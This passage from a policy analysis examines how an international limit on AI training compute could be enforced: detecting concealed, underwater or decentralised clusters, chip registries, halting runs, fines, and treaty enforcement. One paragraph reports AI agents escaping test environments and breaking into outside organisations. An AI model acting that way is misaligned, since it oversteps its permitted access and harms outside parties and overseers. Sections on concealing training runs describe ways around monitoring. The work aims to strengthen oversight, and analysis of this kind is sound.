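Each time the threshold is cut tenfold, a site one-tenth the size is enough to exceed it, and more buildings look like such a site. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide are above 10 MW, and between 10,000 and 30,000 are above 0.1 MW. Millions of ordinary businesses also each have electricity use similar to that of a 0.1 MW data centre.

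Their finding that detection weakens sharply below about 10,000 H100-equivalents rests, as they acknowledge, on a single analysis of satellite images by Joshua Clymer. His software identified every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that, the largest of which drew 3.2 MW. The sample therefore gives little idea of how well detection works between 3 and 10 MW. Intelligence agencies may also have better methods than those published. The physical reasoning about cooling equipment supports the same general conclusion, but 10,000 is the scale at which one researcher succeeded, not a proven limit.

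A violator could also take longer than a month to train a model. A site with 1,000 H100s, which is too small for satellites to recognise, could exceed even a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP if it ran undetected for most of a year.

Better chips make the problem worse even if the threshold stays the same. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that the work a chip does per watt rises by a factor of 1.6 each year. If the central body also cut the threshold threefold every year to keep up with better algorithms, the power needed for a month-long violation would fall almost fivefold each year. A violation that needed 10 MW at the start would need about 2 MW a year later and 0.4 MW the year after that.

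### Deliberate concealment

A government that wanted to hide a cluster could put it underground or inside a factory that already uses a lot of power. It could also generate its own electricity. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs about 130 MW, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers could supply. Seismic and acoustic sensors can help confirm a suspicion about an underground site, but they have to be nearby, and the operator can dampen the vibrations. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a concealed cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. They say the effect of concealment is among the least certain parts of their study.

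The seabed is a less promising place to hide a data center. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents in underwater capsules. It finds that power and cooling would be manageable, and that a satellite would probably not detect the heat except in calm, shallow water. The main obstacle is repairs. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, and technicians can't easily reseat a cable inside a sealed capsule. Construction would also attract attention, since only about 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables.

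These obstacles shrink as the threshold falls. At the same failure rate, a 1,000-chip run lasting 29 days would have about 14 interruptions, some of which software could fix. It would need about 1 MW, roughly what the company Subsea Cloud advertises for a single capsule, although Teague and colleagues could not confirm that any of its capsules are operating. Sites on land would still be cheaper and easier to repair, so inspectors should probably focus on warehouses first.

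Undeclared chips might be inside a declared data centre. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the building with its design documents to check for hidden rooms, as IAEA inspectors do at nuclear plants. They would also use the records of companies that supply data centres with other specialised parts.

### Training spread over many sites

A violator might not need a large building. In decentralised training, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps and then sends the other sites a compressed summary of the changes, which an internet connection can carry.

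The public runs are still small by frontier standards, but they have grown quickly. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens at sites on three continents. By the usual formula, that took 6 × 10²² FLOP. Participants trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens and released it in March 2026. That run took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, eight times as much. This is about a twentieth of a 10²⁵ limit, but almost half of the 10²⁴ limit that Scher and colleagues propose. The run is one of the largest public ones of this kind, though others may since have passed it.

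The draft allows sites of up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. If decentralised training lost no efficiency, 625 sites of that size could together reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days, and 63 could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in the same time. Real runs lose efficiency, and a hidden run would also have to keep its participants secret, which none of the public projects had to do. Even so, a central body that set its limit at 10²⁴ FLOP could not assume that clusters below the registration size were harmless.

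Decentralised training is much easier to hide from a search for buildings than from a registry of chips. The 625 sites would still need 10,000 chips between them, which someone would have to buy. Baker and colleagues similarly say that whistleblower programmes and records of who has held each chip could work even if developers split training between small clusters. Consumer graphics cards are a more serious gap. Koopmanschap and Barten leave them out of their analysis, but expect methods that need little bandwidth to make more use of them.

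### Whistleblowers and intelligence

A hidden cluster with no visible signature still needs engineers, electricians and someone to pay the bills, and any of them could reveal it. The United States may soon reward people who report illegal chip exports. In May 2026 the Senate unanimously passed a bill to create such a programme, as Sen. Mark Warner's office announced in *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026).

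Whistleblowing is also less likely to expose small sites, because fewer people know about them. If each of 100 insiders independently has a 2% chance of reporting a site, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. With ten insiders, it is about 18%. The real chance depends heavily on loyalty, fear and the size of the reward, and a state laboratory could choose staff who were unlikely to talk. Rewards would have to rise as the threshold fell, and informants from authoritarian countries would need somewhere safe to go.

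National intelligence agencies have found well-hidden facilities before. In September 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom. They had followed the project for years and exposed it before Iran began enrichment there. Agencies would have less time to find an AI cluster, since a developer could move in a few thousand chips and finish a training run within weeks. They would do better to watch for purchases of chips and the recruitment of researchers than to wait for signs of training.

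Police can search buildings in their own country, but they are unlikely to look hard for a cluster their government is hiding. Koopmanschap and Barten don't model how the United States and China would check each other's searches, or what would happen after one of them found undeclared capacity. The independent checks in the draft by Scher and colleagues would make it harder for either country to protect its own violation.

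### Registering chips early and slowing the research

Registering chips early is the best way to deal with the problem of small sites. If every new chip were registered from today, the hidden stock would stop growing, and authorities would have to search only for older chips, some of which would wear out each year. Each year without a registry adds chips whose owners may later be impossible to trace. Governments could start a registry before agreeing on any limit, because they already have reasons to track chip exports.

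Even with a registry, older chips could be missing, and a lower threshold would let them form more clusters large enough to break the limit. If a million chips were missing, they could form at most 100 clusters of 10,000, but 1,000 clusters of 1,000. A violation would also cost less. At Scher and colleagues' price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, the chips for a month-long training run of 10²⁵ FLOP cost about $310 million. Those for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP cost about $31 million, which many more companies and criminal groups could afford.

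Restrictions on research could slow the fall in the threshold. If a ban reduced the yearly improvement in algorithms from threefold to 1.5-fold, the central body would need to cut the threshold tenfold only every five to six years, instead of about every two. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that endangers verification, which could plausibly include better methods of decentralised training. They propose to enforce these restrictions through interviews and whistleblowers, among other means.

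A small team can do much of this research on a few chips, and the result may be an idea short enough to send in an email. Inspectors who struggle to find 1,000 chips would find such research even harder to detect. A ban would probably still slow progress, because researchers could no longer publish openly or build on one another's results, but Koopmanschap and Barten leave the size of the effect to future work. The central body therefore could not count on the extra years when deciding how quickly to register chips.

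Before each vote to lower the threshold, the central body could test its own searchers. A member state would set up a few decoy sites of the size needed to exceed the new threshold, with chips running permitted work, and the searchers would try to find them without help. If they found most of the 10,000-chip sites but almost none of the 1,000-chip ones, member states would know before voting that enforcing a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would depend mainly on the registry and informants.

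## What a national regulator can do about a breach

Suppose inspectors find a violation. The limit is 10²⁵ FLOP, and a developer has approval to train a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP on 20,000 H100-equivalents. The run should finish on day 12, but on day 13 the power readings show that the chips are still training. At about 7 × 10²³ FLOP a day, the run will pass the limit in about 35 hours.

An order to halt could take effect within that time, but a fine might take a year and a criminal trial longer. The table lists the powers a national law could give a regulator, roughly from fastest to slowest. The slower powers mostly do more lasting damage if the regulator is wrong, so they need stronger evidence.

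| Power | Time needed | What the regulator must show | Who decides | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information demand | Hours, or weeks if a court has to enforce it | The data are relevant to compliance | Regulator | Court, before any penalty for refusing |
| Halt order | Hours | Good reason to believe the run breaks its approval or the limit | Regulator | Judge within days, while the order stands |
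| Disconnection by the data centre | Hours | The developer has ignored a halt order | Regulator | Same as for a halt order |
| Custody of the model | Days | Probable cause that it came from an unlawful run | Judge | Request for its return |
| Licence withdrawal | Weeks to months | A serious or deliberate breach | Regulator | Tribunal or court |
| Deletion of the model | Months | The breach itself, after a full hearing | Court | Must end before deletion |
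| Fine | Months to years | The breach, often with intent or negligence | Regulator or court | Court, which can change the amount |
| Criminal penalty | Years | Guilt beyond reasonable doubt | Criminal court | Higher court |

### Demanding information

The regulator would start by demanding the cluster's job records, the latest checkpoint and an explanation. It would need little evidence to do this, because the aim is to find out whether there is a breach. Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer for any information it needs to assess compliance. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for false or incomplete answers. American agencies usually have to go to court if a company ignores a subpoena, which can take weeks. An AI statute could avoid that delay by making live access to chip records a condition of every training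 licence.

So far the EU has used its new powers slowly. The Commission's AI Office could enforce the rules on general-purpose models from 2 August 2026, and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More requests followed after AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments over the summer and broke into outside organisations. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient, Constantin (2026) reports from Euronews in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. On 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies and preparing formal investigations, which might open that month or in January, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

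That pace may be reasonable for an inquiry into past incidents, but in two months the cluster in the example could perform another 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, four times the limit. More staff would help. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that the EU employ at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

### Stopping the run

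Article IV of the draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It* requires a state to report and halt any training run it finds above the limit, regardless of the developer's intent or the model's capability. The developer's main defence would be that the run stayed below the limit or fell under an exception that two-thirds of the Executive Council had approved, such as one for medical technology.

The draft sets no deadline for halting a run and doesn't specify which official can order the halt, leaving both to national law. It also applies only to runs above the limit, which the example run won't exceed for another 35 hours. A national statute should let the regulator stop a run as soon as it exceeds its approval.

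American mining law gives federal inspectors a similar power. Under a 1977 act, they must order a surface mine to stop work at once if a violation creates an imminent danger to the public. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court ruled that mine operators were not entitled to a hearing first, partly because they could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days.

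No AI law now in force expressly grants a power of this kind. The closest is Article 93 of the EU AI Act, which lets the European Commission request that a developer reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Although these are called requests, the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one. In September, a Commission spokesman said publicly that it could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

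A recall removes a model from the market, so it doesn't affect one still in training. The Commission might argue that pausing a training run is a way to reduce a risk, but it could request a pause only after an evaluation had raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. The act's definition of a general-purpose model, in the text published by the Future of Life Institute, also excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market. Lawyers quoted in October thought this exemption put the two companies' tests, which ended in break-ins, outside the AI Office's authority. Officials may respond that the break-ins show a failure of risk assessment. If the exemption does cover those tests, it very probably also covers a training run for an unreleased model.

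*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that the US government could require companies to pause with almost no preparation. One simple version would make companies use all their computing to serve customers until the government allowed training again. The chips would keep earning money, and inspectors could check for training from outside with power sensors. The pause would still need a legal basis. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of steel mills to prevent a strike, because Congress had not authorised it. A company could make the same argument against a presidential order to stop training.

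If the developer ignores the order, the regulator can turn to the data centre. A cloud provider can end one customer's access in minutes without affecting its other customers. Cutting the building's power could interrupt unrelated services, so the law should allow it only when the operator refuses to help or can't isolate the chips. The law should also protect the provider from being sued by its customer. American sanctions law already gives that protection to banks and other companies that freeze property in good faith on government orders.

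### Taking the model away

A halted run leaves a partly trained model, which the developer could copy to other chips. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, small enough to fit on a cheap portable drive. Inspectors would therefore need to secure the files at about the same time they stop the run. With a judge's warrant, they could lock the developer's copies and keep one encrypted copy under seal.

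The regulator should order deletion of the model much later, because nobody can reverse deletion if an appeal succeeds, and the model is evidence of how much training took place. Even after deletion, the regulator can't be sure that no copy remains, so in practice it would rely on a sworn statement from the company's officers, with criminal penalties if the statement is false.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has already made companies delete models. In 2021 the photo app Everalbum agreed to delete facial recognition models developed with its users' photos, after the FTC accused it of misleading those users. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to delete algorithms built with data it had allegedly collected from children without their parents' consent.

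Both orders were settlements, and both rested on how the company had obtained or used people's data. The FTC would have no similar case against a developer that trained a model on lawful data with ten times the permitted computation. It might have one if the developer had publicly promised to respect the limit, because the agency could treat a false promise as deceptive. Congress would do better to give the AI regulator explicit power to ask a court to order deletion.

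### Licences, fines and prosecutions

Withdrawing a licence would stop a company from starting further training runs. American administrative law normally requires the agency to give written notice and a chance to comply first, unless the breach was wilful or public safety requires faster action. None of the AI laws in the EU, California or New York licenses training, so their regulators have no licence to withdraw. Withdrawal is also a blunt penalty when hospitals or government departments depend on the company's models. A regulator would find it easier to suspend permission for new training and let the company keep running its existing models.

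The EU has the largest fines. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher, if it finds that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Detailed procedures covering access to the Commission's file and time limits for bringing a case, among other things, took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

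California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue for them, and a court decides the case. A company can be penalized for failing to publish or report what the law requires, making false statements about risk, or failing to follow its own safety framework. New York's amended RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, sets a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

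Criminal charges can punish individuals whom a fine on the company would not. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president for rodents in a company warehouse, even though prosecutors didn't have to prove that he intended any violation. He was fined $250. Courts would be much less willing to send someone to prison without proof of intent. A training law could reserve prison for executives and engineers who knew that a run was over the limit, or who lied to inspectors about it. Lying would often be easier to prove, since it doesn't require an exact count of FLOP.

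### Bills before the US Congress

The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which Politico published in October, would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators, whom the companies may pay, would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report such a risk to the Commerce Department.

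Commerce would then have to convince a federal court to issue a blocking order. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, points out that the judge would give no deference to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to weigh the harm the order would cause to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to weigh the harm of not blocking the model. This criticism is fair because federal judges ordinarily consider the harm on both sides before they issue an injunction.

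The draft would be no use for enforcing a compute limit because it requires proof of imminent harm, while a compute limit is meant to let a regulator act before anyone knows how dangerous a model is. On day 13 of the example run, nobody has tested the unfinished model, so Commerce could hardly show that the model was about to kill anyone. The number of FLOP would be irrelevant to the court. Even the evaluators' 72 hours are about twice the time left.

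The draft is also weaker than what Anthropic proposed in June. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes the June plan as a testing regime, modelled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. OpenAI's plan from the same month would require government testing before release, but the testers couldn't block a model, and the developer could release it if the testers missed their deadline. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to rewrite the October draft's clause overriding state laws after safety advocates criticised the draft.

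Two other bills rely on oversight and penalties. The FRONTIER Act, which members of the House proposed in July, would require independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with heavier duties for larger developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was trying to add rules on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In September, Senators Schatz and Warner introduced a bill to create a permanent AI Safety Board. The bill would set penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, 2026).

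No law in force gives a regulator express power to stop a training run because it is too large. The EU can remove a finished model from its market, and the FTC can seek deletion in some cases, but otherwise the authorities can only punish the developer afterwards.

| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Power to stop a training run | What it provides instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | None expressly, though the Commission might try to require a pause | Recall of models, fines up to 3% of turnover |
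| SB 53 | In force | None | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Applies from January 2027 | None | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| FTC orders | In use since 2019 | None for exceeding a compute limit | Deletion of models built through unfair or deceptive conduct |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | None in the sponsors' summary | Audits and incident reports |
| Schatz–Warner bill | Bill | None reported | Up to $250,000 per violation per day |
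| Anthropic draft | Draft | None, because it covers release and use | Court order against a model that poses an imminent risk |

### Whether a fine would deter

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if

p × F > G

where p is the probability that the regulator detects and proves the breach, F is the fine and G is what the company gains from it.

OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion, according to press reports, so the EU's maximum fine of 3% would be about $390 million. The gain from a breach is harder to estimate. Suppose an unlawful run of 10²⁶ FLOP gave a company of this size 10% more revenue for one year, and half of the increase was profit before the cost of training. The extra profit would be $650 million. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $140 million, which leaves a gain of $510 million. Under these assumptions, the maximum fine would be smaller than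 the gain, even if the regulator caught every violator.

The American penalties are far smaller. California's attorney general would have to prove more than 500 separate violations to cancel out the gain. The daily penalty in the Schatz–Warner bill would come to about $33 million if it applied to the 130 days that this run would spend above a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP. Legislators set these amounts to punish missing reports, so the penalties are too small to deter a company from breaking a ban.

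Taking the model away changes the result. If the regulator seizes it before the company earns anything from it, the company loses the $140 million it spent on training as well as the fine. The run is then a bad bet if

p × (F + 140) > (1 − p) × 510

with amounts in millions of dollars.

| Probability of detection | Fine needed if the company keeps the model | Fine needed if it loses the model |
|---|---|---|
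| 90% | $570 million | None |
| 50% | $1.02 billion | $370 million |
| 18% | $2.8 billion | $2.2 billion |

If the chance of detection were 50%, the EU's maximum fine would be just enough to deter a breach, provided the regulator also confiscated the model. The last row uses the chance that at least one of ten insiders reports a hidden site. For a site with so few insiders, the fine would have to exceed a sixth of the company's revenue even with confiscation, so finding more of these sites would help more than raising the fine.

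These figures depend on a guess about the gain, but whether a fine deters the company depends on the company's own guess. If its leaders believed the run would produce a superintelligent system, they might value it above everything the company owned. No fine could then deter them, because a company can't lose more than it has. Delay also weakens fines. A company that discounts future costs by 15% a year would treat a $390 million fine due in three years as about $256 million today.

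Turnover is also a poor basis for fining a start-up that has no sales yet. The EU's maximum fine for such a company is €15 million, about a tenth of what the example run costs. A training law could instead set the maximum at 3% of turnover or ten times the market price of the computation, whichever is higher. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the second figure would be about $1.4 billion, regardless of the developer's sales.

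### Halting first and hearing the company afterwards

Since fines are unreliable, enforcement depends heavily on whether the regulator can stop a run before a court has heard the company. The AI Act falls back on EU product law for developers' procedural rights (reproduced in Springlex, 2024), and that law normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts. During that period, the example cluster would perform almost another 10²⁵ FLOP. A cluster five times as large could start a new run and reach the limit in three days. In urgent cases, the law lets authorities act first and hear the company as soon as possible afterwards, and a run close to the limit clearly justifies using that exception.

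A short mistaken halt is fairly cheap because the developer can save a checkpoint and resume later. Halting training on 20,000 chips for three days costs about $2.9 million if the chips sit idle, and less if they can serve customers. If the regulator wrongly declines to halt training, the result could be a dangerous model that people can copy. This difference justifies acting on weaker evidence than a court would need to impose a fine.

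The evidence for halting a run can't be too weak, because almost all training will be lawful. Suppose a country has 1,000 runs a month and five of them break the limit. A test that catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of lawful runs would flag about five violations and ten lawful runs. If the regulator halted every flagged run, two-thirds of the halts would be mistaken. Requiring a second, independent test of the same quality would reduce that to about one in 50. Power readings and the provider's chip-hour records might serve as the two tests, as long as they didn't both rely on the same estimate of utilisation.

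Governments could also abuse the power to halt training. An administration that disliked a company could stop its most important run on a pretext, and even a few weeks' delay might let rivals catch up. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote its draft to protect itself after the executive branch had targeted it. The fear is reasonable and is a good argument for involving a judge, but a weaker one for making the government win in court before a run stops. CCIA Europe (2026), a technology industry association, similarly asked the Commission to strengthen developers' rights of defence in its procedures for evaluations and fines. Stronger rights do little harm in a fine case, since the decision isn't urgent.

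A workable law would let a senior official halt a training run for 72 hours on the basis of two independent measurements. To extend the halt, the regulator would have to persuade a judge that the run had probably exceeded what was approved or the compute limit. The judge wouldn't need to decide whether the model was dangerous. If the regulator was wrong, the state would pay for the lost chip time, which would discourage careless orders without making the regulator afraid to act.

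The treaty would have to recognize a national court's ruling that a run was below the limit. Under the draft in *If Anyone Builds It*, a run found to be above the limit can resume only with the central body's approval, so a developer could win an appeal by showing that the regulator miscounted and still be unable to train. The drafters could avoid this by giving the central body a few days to present its own measurements to the court. If the court still found that the run was below the limit, the developer could resume under continuous monitoring.

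## What happens when a regulator or a state does not enforce the limit

A regulator's powers help only if it uses them. Suppose a company in a member state is training a model on 20,000 H100-equivalents and has passed the limit of 10²⁵ FLOP. The central body's sensors show that the chips are still training, but the national regulator does nothing.

A regulator may be unable to enforce the limit because it has no trained inspectors or no legal power to stop a training run, in which case it needs help. If it is unwilling to act because ministers want to protect the company, it needs a deadline, after which someone else acts in its place. If the government is doing the training itself, the regulator works for the violator, and only other states can respond.

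All three cases look the same from outside at first, because the training run continues. An easy way to tell them apart is for the central body to offer inspectors. A government that lacks its own should be glad to receive a team within days. One that wants months of talks about the visit probably has another reason for delay, although it could be an innocent one, such as military computers in the same building.

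### Asking first, then agreeing a plan

Under Article XI of the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state that suspects a breach notifies the suspected state, which must acknowledge the message within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which they based the article, allows ten days. In October 2021, 45 states used that convention's procedure to ask Russia about the poisoning of opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and Russia replied with questions of its own.

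Even in five days, the cluster in the example would perform another 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the query should include a request to pause the chips until the government answers. The pause would do little harm to a government that has nothing to hide.

The Montreal Protocol offers a model for dealing with a government that admits it can't enforce the limit. Under the protocol, a party that cannot meet its obligations despite honest efforts can report itself. A committee of ten parties reviews the case and recommends a response. The full meeting of the parties can then offer help, issue a caution or suspend some of the party's rights under the treaty.

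In 1995 Russia and several of its neighbours told the other parties that they would miss the 1996 deadline for ending the use of chlorofluorocarbons. The parties responded to Russia by restricting its exports of the chemicals and making international aid depend on Russia's progress. Donors then paid to close the Russian factories, and production ended in December 2000. Russia had objected to the trade restrictions, but it accepted the money and eventually complied.

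Five-year compliance plans worked for the ozone layer, but one would be no use against a training run. An AI compliance plan should begin with the chips switched off or under outside monitoring. The state could then take as long as it needed to train inspectors and amend its law. Rich members would probably have to pay for some of this, because otherwise poor countries with a few large data centres would have good reason not to report their problems.

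### Inspecting at short notice

If the explanation isn't convincing, other states can ask for a challenge inspection. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the suspected state must open the site within 24 hours. Until it does, officials from another party may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. That should stop anyone from driving away with thousands of chips, but staff could erase the job records in minutes. Inspectors would still find the chips, along with cooling and power equipment that the owner would have to explain.

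The Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. The version accompanying *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* avoids this by requiring only a majority of its 15-member council. Inspections are even harder to block under the Chemical Weapons Convention, where they go ahead unless three-quarters of that convention's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop them.

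No state has requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention since it took effect in 1997. An accusing state has to reveal something about its intelligence, and will look foolish if the inspectors find nothing. The accused state may retaliate by requesting an inspection in return. It can also keep inspectors out of the site itself for up to 108 hours after they reach the country, which is long enough to clean up a small laboratory.

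The threat of inspection may still have deterred some violations, though nobody can measure that. But the procedure has gone unused for almost 30 years, so states have little reason to fear it. An AI treaty could require every large member to host a fixed number of inspections each year, at sites that other members choose. Inspections would then be routine, and requesting one would not amount to an accusation.

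Both drafts allow at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. That cap would need to rise whenever the threshold fell. If intelligence agencies flagged 50 suspicious buildings in a country under a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, inspectors could visit 40% of them in a year. If the limit fell to 10²⁴ and smaller sites brought the list to 500, inspectors could visit only 4%.

### Acting in the regulator's place

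EU law has two ways to bypass a national bank supervisor, one of which lets the European Central Bank (ECB) take over the supervision of a smaller bank. The ECB took over supervision of PNB Banka in Latvia in March 2019, at the Latvian regulator's request. By mid-August it had concluded that the bank was failing, and the bank closed.

The second route applies when a national authority breaks EU law. The European Banking Authority, an EU agency, can investigate and recommend a remedy. If the national authority still doesn't comply after a formal opinion from the European Commission, the agency can in some cases give orders directly to the bank involved. Even getting to a recommendation has been difficult. In 2019 the agency's staff proposed a finding against the Danish and Estonian supervisors of Danske Bank, whose Estonian branch had handled about €200 billion in payments, many of them suspicious.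 The agency's board, made up of national supervisors, voted the proposal down.

An AI treaty should let the international body's technical staff decide when to bypass a national regulator, since a board of regulators may be reluctant to condemn a fellow regulator. National law could make the body's order to halt directly binding on the company and the data centre if the regulator hasn't acted within 72 hours of a warning. National courts would punish anyone who disobeyed the order.

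An order from the international body to a company would deal with a timid or captured regulator, as long as the country's courts and police still enforced it. The body has no police of its own, so it couldn't enforce an order against a company that the government was determined to protect. Expiring licences in the chips would give it more power, because it could decline to renew them. Neither approach would do much against a state that trained models on chips it had built or modified itself.

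### Going to a tribunal

A tribunal can settle whether a breach occurred, which matters when the parties disagree about how to count FLOP. But the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, have both ignored rulings they disliked. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbours. The United States rejected the judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance. China refused to take part in the Philippines' case over the South China Sea and dismissed the 2016 ruling against it.

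Trade tribunals have had more success getting states to comply because the winning side can retaliate. In November 2003 the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against American steel tariffs, and the EU prepared to put its own tariffs on about $2.2 billion of American goods. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs within a month. China likewise ended its export quotas on rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, after losing a WTO case in 2014.

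These cases show that great powers sometimes give way to a court when the dispute is about money and the other side has a lawful way to hurt them. Their leaders would probably be less flexible about a technology they considered vital to national security. The tariffs in the steel case also stayed in place for 21 months. Since December 2019, the WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear new cases because the United States has blocked the appointment of judges.

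### Chips, sanctions and the Security Council

Other states could stop supplying chips to a violator without waiting for a court. Decisions under the Montreal Protocol often warn a party in breach that exporters may stop selling it the chemicals concerned. The closest precedent for chips is the 2020 United States rule that barred manufacturers using American technology from making advanced chips for the Chinese company Huawei. Huawei's revenue fell by more than a quarter the next year, but by August 2023 it was selling a phone with an advanced processor made in China.

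An embargo like this slows a country down over several years but doesn't affect the chips it already owns. Each cut to the threshold shortens the time the country would need to reach it with those chips. A state with 500,000 H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 14 hours, whereas a run at the earlier limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would take almost two months.

Iran's nuclear programme shows what sanctions and the Security Council can achieve, and how long it can take. The IAEA reported Iran to the Council in February 2006. The Council ordered Iran to suspend some of its nuclear work, and imposed the first sanctions in December when Iran refused. Several more rounds followed, and the sanctions helped to bring about an agreement in 2015, nine years after the IAEA's report, in which Iran accepted strict limits and inspections.

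On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council again, by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions. The board had been considering the move since it found Iran in non-compliance 15 months earlier, in June 2025 (ABC News, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*, 2026). Russia and China voted against the referral, and Massoud reported the next day that they also opposed reviving the committee that oversees UN sanctions on Iran (*Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*, 2026).

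Later that month Russia and China vetoed an American proposal to extend by a year the mandate of the UN's expert panel on the Iran sanctions. According to Euronews' *Russia, China block US push to maintain UN oversight of Iran sanctions* (2026), 11 of the Council's 15 members had voted for it. A veto now obliges the General Assembly to hold a debate, though the Assembly can't overturn the veto. At the debate China blamed the impasse on the American withdrawal from the 2015 agreement and on two rounds of strikes during negotiations, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026).

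The 2015 agreement with Iran kept a friendly government from using its veto to block the return of sanctions. If a member of the agreement complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. They returned in September 2025. The Council could back an AI treaty in the same way, with sanctions that take effect automatically after a finding by the technical body. But because the expert panel was vetoed, the UN has no such panel to monitor whether states apply the sanctions. The permanent members would also probably not accept an automatic penalty for themselves.

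The table shows how much training the 20,000-chip cluster could do while each procedure ran its course.

| Step | Precedent | Time | FLOP in that time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Questions to Russia, 2021 | 10 days allowed | 7 × 10²⁴ | Counter-questions |
| Compliance plan | Russia and the ozone treaty | About 5 years | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | Factories closed |
| Challenge inspection | Chemical Weapons Convention | About 5 days allowed | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | Never used |
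| Direct action | ECB and PNB Banka | 5½ months | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Bank closed |
| Tribunal | US steel tariffs | 21 months | 4 × 10²⁶ | Tariffs lifted |
| Loss of chips | Huawei | About 3 years of disruption | 8 × 10²⁶ | Partial recovery with domestic chips |
| Referral and sanctions | Iran, 2006 | 10 months to first sanctions | 2 × 10²⁶ | A deal after nine years |

Several of these steps eventually worked, but only the inspection could plausibly interrupt a training run. The slower steps would mainly influence whether a government breaks the limit again. States should therefore start all of these steps in parallel when the evidence is good.

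### What 31 arms control agreements suggest

All of these responses depend on evidence that other governments believe. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues examined whether states build stronger checks for more dangerous weapons by comparing the strength of verification in 31 arms control agreements from the database of the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University.

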